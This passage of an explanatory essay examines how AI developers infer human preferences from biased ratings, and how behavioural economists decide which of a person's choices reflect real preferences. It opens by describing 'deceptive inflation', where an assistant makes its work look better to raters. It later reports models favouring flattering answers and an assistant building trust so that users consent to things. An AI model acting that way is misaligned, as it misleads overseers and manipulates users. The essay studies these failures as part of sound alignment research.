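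They define two ways such training goes wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the assistant makes its work look better than it is, as above. In *overjustification*, it sacrifices some of the work's real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy that maximises apparent value but is worse than the best policy must do at least one of these. Overjustification can also lead to long answers, since a rater who can't check the work may want more evidence of it.

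A developer who knows what raters believe can try to correct for it. In the example, ratings of logs without errors reveal only that

0.8 × success + 0.2 × hidden failure = 3.6

which many pairs of values satisfy. Suppose another kind of log leaves raters 50% sure of success and looks worth 1.5 to them. This gives a second equation, and the two together have only one solution, 5 and −2. (Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so the developer also has to fix the value of a visible failure.) Lang and colleagues show that in some cases ratings determine the values this way, while in others an ambiguity remains that can allow arbitrarily large regret. In small experiments, modelling what raters could see improved the results.

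This correction needs an accurate model of raters' beliefs, which is as hard to check as a model of their biases. If raters were 95% sure of success, a developer who assumed they were 80% sure would infer the wrong values. Lang and colleagues prove that the method is somewhat robust to such errors, but they also give an example in which no model of the rater leads to a good result. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work on raters' beliefs.

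### Changing the raters to fit the model

A developer can also try to make raters behave as the model of them assumes, instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in driving games like the one above. They displayed each clip's total reward or shortfall, taught people to calculate it, or just changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to judge by total reward, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to judge by shortfall.

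| What the researchers changed | Model they wanted people to follow | Did people's choices fit it better? | Did the inferred reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the quantity | Shortfall | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Total reward | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Taught people to calculate it | Shortfall | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
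| Taught it in one game, tested in another | Shortfall | No clear change | Yes |
| Changed the question | Total reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Changed the question | Shortfall | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

The first method is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could display the true reward wouldn't need to infer it. The other two are usable in practice, but their tests had only nine or ten people in each group. Learning to calculate shortfall and then learning a new game seems to have tired people out, which may be why that training didn't carry over.

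The inferred reward got worse in only one case, in which people had followed the total-reward model closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards under that model. Getting raters to follow a model removes the misspecification, but it doesn't help if their choices then lack the information the developer needs.

The effects of wording are also hard to predict. In a game where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up. The question instead shifted their choices significantly towards judging the decisions.

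These methods are less directly useful for most current chatbot training, in which raters compare single replies and the two models make the same predictions. A developer might still try to reduce length bias by asking raters a different question, such as which answer contains more useful information. Raters would then probably give less weight to padding, but also to tone or thoroughness that they wanted. In the experiments, people had learned the rewards beforehand, so the researchers could tell whether a new question brought their answers closer to the truth. With real ratings, a developer would have to decide in advance what raters should care about.

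### What developers say about rater bias

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give raters' preference for longer answers as an example of human bias. They mention collecting feedback in ways that avoid the bias, or modelling the bias and inverting the model to recover what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann described the limits of the second approach, which works only as well as the model of the bias. Google DeepMind presents these as possible approaches, not as a description of how it trains its current models.

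Its broader plan is *amplified oversight*, or using AI to help people supervise AI. The paper argues that people alone won't be able to supervise systems more capable than they are. Google DeepMind has also had a team called Rater Assist, according to the acknowledgements of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

Training on human ratings still requires a model of the rater, even when an AI helps with the rating. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) observes that oversight ultimately rests on human judgement, and that people working under time pressure make errors that training then passes on to the AI system. An assistant could catch some of these errors, but only if it doesn't make the same ones. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare answers, the models picked the more flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while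 people picked it about half the time. Raters who relied on those models' advice might have rewarded more flattery than they would have on their own.

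## Which preferences count as the real ones?

The calculations so far have counted later benefits in full, which makes salad the better lunch for Ben. He usually chooses salad when he orders a week ahead but not when he orders at the table, so an assistant has to decide which choice shows what he really wants. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, and they disagree much more about Ben than about Cara, whose only mistake is a false belief about the salad.

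### What people would choose without errors

The most common answer is that people's real preferences are the ones they would act on if nothing went wrong. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) similarly distinguishes the preferences that would explain a person's behaviour from *normative preferences*, which represent the person's actual interests.

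Researchers working on reward inference usually take this view for granted. Horter and colleagues, who use a judge to discount biased ratings, are unusually explicit in assuming that people have true preferences that a bias can obscure. They try to recover what a rater would have said without the bias.

This works well for Cara. If she learned the salad's true benefit, she would nearly always order it, and she would probably agree that she had been making a mistake. Ben's case is harder. He already knows what the salad is worth, and he hasn't miscalculated. Of Thaler and Sunstein's conditions, only self-control could change his order. But to say that he lacks self-control, we have to assume that the plan he made last week expresses his real view and that his choice at the table is a lapse rather than a change of mind.

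Beshears and colleagues suggest six kinds of evidence about normative preferences. Applied to Ben, they point in different directions:

| Evidence | What it suggests for Ben |
|---|---|
| Fit a model that includes the bias, then remove the bias | Salad |
| Require an explicit choice | Cake at the table, salad a week ahead |
| See what people choose once they have a lot of experience | Cake, which he still orders after years of lunches |
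| Average many people's choices so that errors cancel out | Whatever most people order |
| Ask him | Probably depends on when one asks |
| Explain the options, then let him choose | No change, because he already understands them |

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this whole approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that economists who "purify" people's preferences picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before they become choices. They object that psychology gives no evidence for such an agent. Research on how people decide describes processes such as attention, memory and feeling, and nobody has shown that these would produce one consistent set of preferences if the errors were removed.

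Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily produce one either. Suppose someone feels like cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. They could reason perfectly from complete information and still feel this way, because what a person feels like eating isn't a conclusion they can get wrong. Similarly, Ben can't calculate how much a pleasure today should count against his health next year.

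This criticism applies directly to the usual setup in reward inference, which assumes that the person has a reward function and that a planner distorts it. It also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model of online platforms, which treats the preferences of the user's forward-looking side as the real ones.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. On his view, purified preferences help to estimate what is good for a person, and nobody has to find them in the person's mind. An assistant could use a reward function in the same way. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but the assistant still has to know what counts as a mistake, which is what is in dispute in Ben's case.

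Sunstein (2018), in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"*, responds to related criticism by separating three kinds of case. In the first, people already have a clear preference and only need help satisfying it, as when they use a navigation app. In the second, they have a self-control problem and know it. In the third, they would be content with whatever they were steered towards, and Sunstein accepts that their own judgment doesn't single out one answer. Ben belongs in the second group if he says he wishes he could resist the cake, but if he says nothing, an assistant can't tell which group he is in from his orders alone.

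### Ranking only what people's choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. They use only what people choose, but separate the options from the conditions under which people choose, such as the time of ordering or the layout of a menu. Their rule ranks x above y if, under all acceptable conditions, the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person's choices conflict, the rule leaves the two options unranked.

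Suppose Ben's choices contain no noise, and the restaurant also sells a dull sandwich that gives him 2 units of enjoyment now and no later benefit. The restaurant sometimes offers a free coffee, also worth 2 units now, but only with the salad. The table shows how much each option is worth to him when he orders.

| Option | At the table | A week ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 6 | 3 |
| Salad | 5 | 5 |
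| Sandwich | 2 | 1 |
| Salad with coffee | 7 | 6 |

Ben ranks the sandwich last both a week ahead and at the table, so an assistant can rule it out. He prefers cake to plain salad at the table but plain salad to cake a week ahead, so the rule doesn't rank those two. He prefers salad with coffee to cake both times, so an assistant could offer that combination without deciding whether he is biased. Ann would also choose it over cake, by 12 to 11.

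Bernheim and Rangel prove that rankings made in this way never form a cycle, so a menu always has at least one option that nothing else beats. But if the menu has only cake and plain salad, neither beats the other, and the assistant still has to bring something. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI systems that keep several goals separate instead of adding them up. When such a system acts, it must still weigh the goals against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time.

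Real choices also contain noise. Ben orders salad at about a quarter of his lunches and sometimes orders cake a week ahead. If the Boltzmann model is right, people will eventually choose every option, so a strict version of the rule couldn't rank any option above another. An assistant would have to decide which choices to dismiss as noise before it could use the rule.

We can rank more options if we exclude choices made under some conditions. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road, even though they know traffic comes from the right. They step out because they misread the situation, not because they want to be run over, so their choice doesn't count. For the same reason, when inferring Cara's preferences, an assistant could disregard her orders until she knows what the salad does for her.

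There is no such evidence for Ben, who understands his options equally well at both times. Salad is the better lunch if we exclude his orders at the table, and cake is if we exclude his advance orders. Choosing which conditions to exclude is therefore another normative assumption, though at least an explicit one.

Someone also has to decide which circumstances are conditions and which are part of the option. Dana eats cake after a run and salad on other days. If running is only a condition, her choices conflict and the rule doesn't rank the two dishes. If "cake after a run" and "cake on a rest day" are different options, she is consistent. Most people would choose the second description because running changes how much good the cake does her. But we could describe Ben the same way, as someone who wants cake when it is in front of him, and then he would have no inconsistency to correct.

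### When a bias is a sensible shortcut

Other critics think that many supposed biases aren't errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers often see biases where there are none, because they judge people by rules of logic or probability that don't suit the situation. A rule of thumb that ignores some information can beat careful calculation when the future is uncertain. For instance, many people divide their savings equally among the available funds. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 more elaborate models on seven datasets and found none consistently better. Gigerenzer calls a rule of thumb *ecologically rational* if it suits the environment where people use it.

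*Resource rationality* is the related idea that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many everyday decisions are too complex for anyone to solve optimally. Suppose that comparing all 20 dishes on a menu would get Ann a lunch worth 0.5 more to her on average, but would take effort that she counts as a loss of 1. She does better to order her usual cake. An observer who ignored the effort would think she had made a mistake that lost her 0.5, and an assistant that made her study the menu would leave her 0.5 worse off overall. An assistant could help her by comparing the dishes itself and suggesting one, since the comparison would take it almost no effort.

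Tan and colleagues also see resource rationality as a way to limit which errors an assistant considers plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without some limit, an assistant can't rule out that people are trying to get what they least want. Doing this would take as much thought as perfect planning and gain people nothing, so an assistant that expects people to spend their effort usefully would consider it unlikely. This expectation is still an assumption, but psychologists can test parts of it by changing how much time people have or how much they have to remember.

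One possible justification for Ben's present bias doesn't fit his orders. If he cancelled the benefit of a healthy lunch half the time by ordering a takeaway in the evening, the salad would be worth 5 on average and cake would be the better choice. But he should then also value the salad at 5 a week ahead, and he would still order cake 73.1% of the time. He actually orders it 11.9% of the time. A more general explanation might fit. If promised benefits have often failed to arrive during his life, taking what is in front of him could be a good habit overall and still a bad one at lunch. An assistant would then have to work out whether lunch is one of the exceptions.

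Correcting one error can also do harm if it was offsetting another. Suppose Ben believed the salad's benefit was 14. At the table he would halve this to 7, which is more than the 6 he gets from cake, and order cake at only 26.9% of lunches. If an assistant told him the true figure was 10, he would go back to ordering cake 73.1% of the time. If later benefits count in full, his average loss would rise from 1.08 to 2.92 per lunch.

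### Asking what people want to want

People also have preferences about their preferences. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) contrasts an addict who wishes he didn't want the drug with one who is happy to want it. Both take the drug, but only the first acts against a desire he identifies with. Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, could be either kind of addict.

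Armstrong (2019) uses such *meta-preferences* in *Research Agenda v0.9*. He proposes starting with small comparisons that people make in their minds, such as Ben's thought that he would feel better this afternoon if he had the salad. An algorithm would weight each comparison and combine them all into one reward function. The person's meta-preferences would help determine the weights and the method of combining the comparisons.

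With Ben, a very simple version might combine only two comparisons. At the table, he prefers cake by 1, and a week ahead, he prefers salad by 2. With equal weights, salad wins by an average of 0.5. If Ben says he wants to live more in the moment, and the algorithm triples the weight of his preference at the table, cake wins by 0.25. If he had said he wanted more discipline, salad would have won by more than 0.5.

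This takes Ben's own view of his conflict seriously, but it has several difficulties:

- People can have conflicting meta-preferences. Ben may want both more discipline and more spontaneity, and a third level of preferences about these wouldn't necessarily settle the matter.
- A preference isn't more genuine just because it is about another preference. Someone brought up to think that all pleasure is shameful may wish they didn't enjoy cake, and might be better off losing the wish than the enjoyment.
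- What people say about their wants depends on when one asks and who is listening. Ben may be keener on discipline the day before lunch than at the table.
- The assistant can only learn about meta-preferences from what Ben says and does, so it needs a model of his errors here too.

In Sadoff and colleagues' grocery experiment, customers who had swapped items were less likely than the others to accept a way to bind themselves. They may not have seen their inconsistency as a problem, or may not have expected to repeat it. Offering people such a commitment is therefore a less reliable test of what they want to want than it seems. Armstrong accepts that different reasonable ways of combining preferences will lead to different answers, and he hopes only for an adequate one.

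### Preferences that people form as they choose

All these approaches assume that a person's real preferences already exist, in their mind or in their choices. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly build their preferences as they go along. They describe four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Ben wants the cake and aims to stay healthy. He may also see himself as someone who takes care of his body, and may value both pleasure and self-discipline. On this account, each layer is really his, and present bias describes how the balance between them shifts as lunch gets closer.

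These layers also change. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If Ben's preference is weak, he may come to like whichever food an assistant serves him for a year, salad or cake, so his satisfaction could seem to support either choice. Asking him about his tastes doesn't avoid the problem, because people construct some of their answers on the spot. For example, they judge a medical treatment differently when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent.

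Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should pay attention to how an assistant changes what people want. They think these changes should be coherent, free of manipulation, based on accurate beliefs and endorsed by the person on reflection, and should leave people more able to act for themselves. They add that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose, for example by discouraging smoking.

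The weak point is the requirement that people endorse the change, because an assistant that can influence what Ben wants can also influence what he endorses. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that builds such a close relationship with its users that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. They consent partly because of trust that the assistant cultivated. To judge whether Ben has "really" endorsed his new taste for salad, the assistant would again need a model of how he forms opinions.

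Tan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. They think people work out what to prefer from their reasons and values, which can't always be measured on one scale. Inferring a reward function may be fine for a narrow task in which people will trade one thing for another, such as money for time on a journey. Outside such tasks, a reward function may leave out much of what matters to even one person. Spizzirri also calls the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function a normative commitment "disguised as a modeling choice". If Ben's pleasure and his health have no common measure, it makes no sense to say that cake makes him 4 units worse off per lunch.

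Tan and colleagues would instead have an assistant follow the standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant should try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. What the assistant should do for Ben then depends on what he has asked of it. A waiter who refused to bring him cake would be overstepping, but a dietary coach he had hired to keep him to his plan would be expected at least to remind him of it.

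Relying on roles has an advantage, because we know more about what good waiters and coaches do than about Ben's reward function. But roles leave many questions unanswered. People disagree about how hard a coach should push, and nobody has much experience with an assistant that is a waiter, coach and companion at once. The assistant also has to learn the standards for these roles from people, whose judgments of good conduct could be as biased as their judgments about what to eat for lunch.

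### Is it paternalistic to correct someone?

*Paternalism* means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. The risk is greatest when someone asks for one thing and the assistant believes they want another. The table shows what each view suggests in two cases. In the first, Ben ordered salad last week and now asks to swap it for cake. In the second, Cara asks for cake because she underrates the salad.

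| Where the assistant looks for guidance | Ben asks for cake | Cara asks for cake |
|---|---|---|
| Choices without error | Keeps the salad, if his request counts as a lapse | Tells her the salad's true benefit |
| Agreement between choices | Can't rank the two, unless someone excludes one of his choices | Tells her, then counts her informed choices |
| Sensible shortcuts | Brings the cake, unless the habit clearly doesn't suit lunch | Tells her, if this takes little effort to follow |
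| Preferences about preferences | Follows the side of himself that he wants to win | Tells her, assuming that she wants accurate beliefs |
| How his preferences develop | Avoids quietly training him to like either dish | Tells her |
| The standards of its role | Brings the cake as a waiter, reminds him of his plan as a coach | Tells her |

Cara's case is easy because telling her something true leaves the decision with her. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends a slightly stronger intervention. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, Mill thinks we may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and they know it, we should warn them and let them decide. Cara is like the person who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Ben knows about the risk, so Mill's argument would allow the assistant to remind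 him but not to withhold the cake.

Thaler and Sunstein answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food first. They recommend arranging choices to help people while leaving every option open. An assistant could preselect salad, for example, and let people change it with one tap.

Such a default can also hurt people. Suppose half of the people who would have ordered cake accept the preselected salad. Ben's average loss then falls from 2.92 to 1.46 per lunch, but Ann's rises from 0.27 to 0.63. The default therefore reduces the average loss across everyone if people like Ann and people like Ben are equally common, but increases it if there are nine people like Ann for every one like Ben. The assistant must have some default because influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify making salad the default.

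Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, argues instead in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they might turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. An assistant that followed this principle would keep both dishes on offer and let Ben change his order. Like an assistant that maximises people's options, it would do little for him if he wanted somebody to take the cake away.

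Horter and colleagues defend correcting the ratings used to train language models, partly for the sake of the models' users. They argue that shortcuts that help a person decide quickly shouldn't pass unexamined into a system that doesn't need them, especially as users may accept its answers with little question. This is a good reason to correct a rater who gets a probability wrong, since other people will rely on the answer, but it doesn't apply to Ben's choice of lunch, which mostly affects him.

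Another defence is that people want machines to look past their words. Horter and colleagues report that people do prefer this under some circumstances, citing their own study, *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?* (2026), presented at a human-robot interaction conference. In *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, Horter gives examples of how a robot might do this. Told to "just toss" a heavy bag of groceries anywhere, it shouldn't throw the bag at the wall. Asked for a tomato when there are none in the house, it could offer a similar ingredient. Told to put the dishes in the dishwasher when some would be damaged, it could check first. In Horter's project, a language model suggests what the person most likely meant, and the robot can then ask.

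In these examples the person has said something other than what they want, or doesn't know something about the kitchen, and would accept the correction as soon as they heard it. A preference for robots that handle such slips is therefore weak evidence that people want to be overruled about things they chose knowingly. Checking with the person also works less well for Ben, who would probably confirm that he wants cake if the assistant asked him at the table, and salad if it had asked a week earlier.
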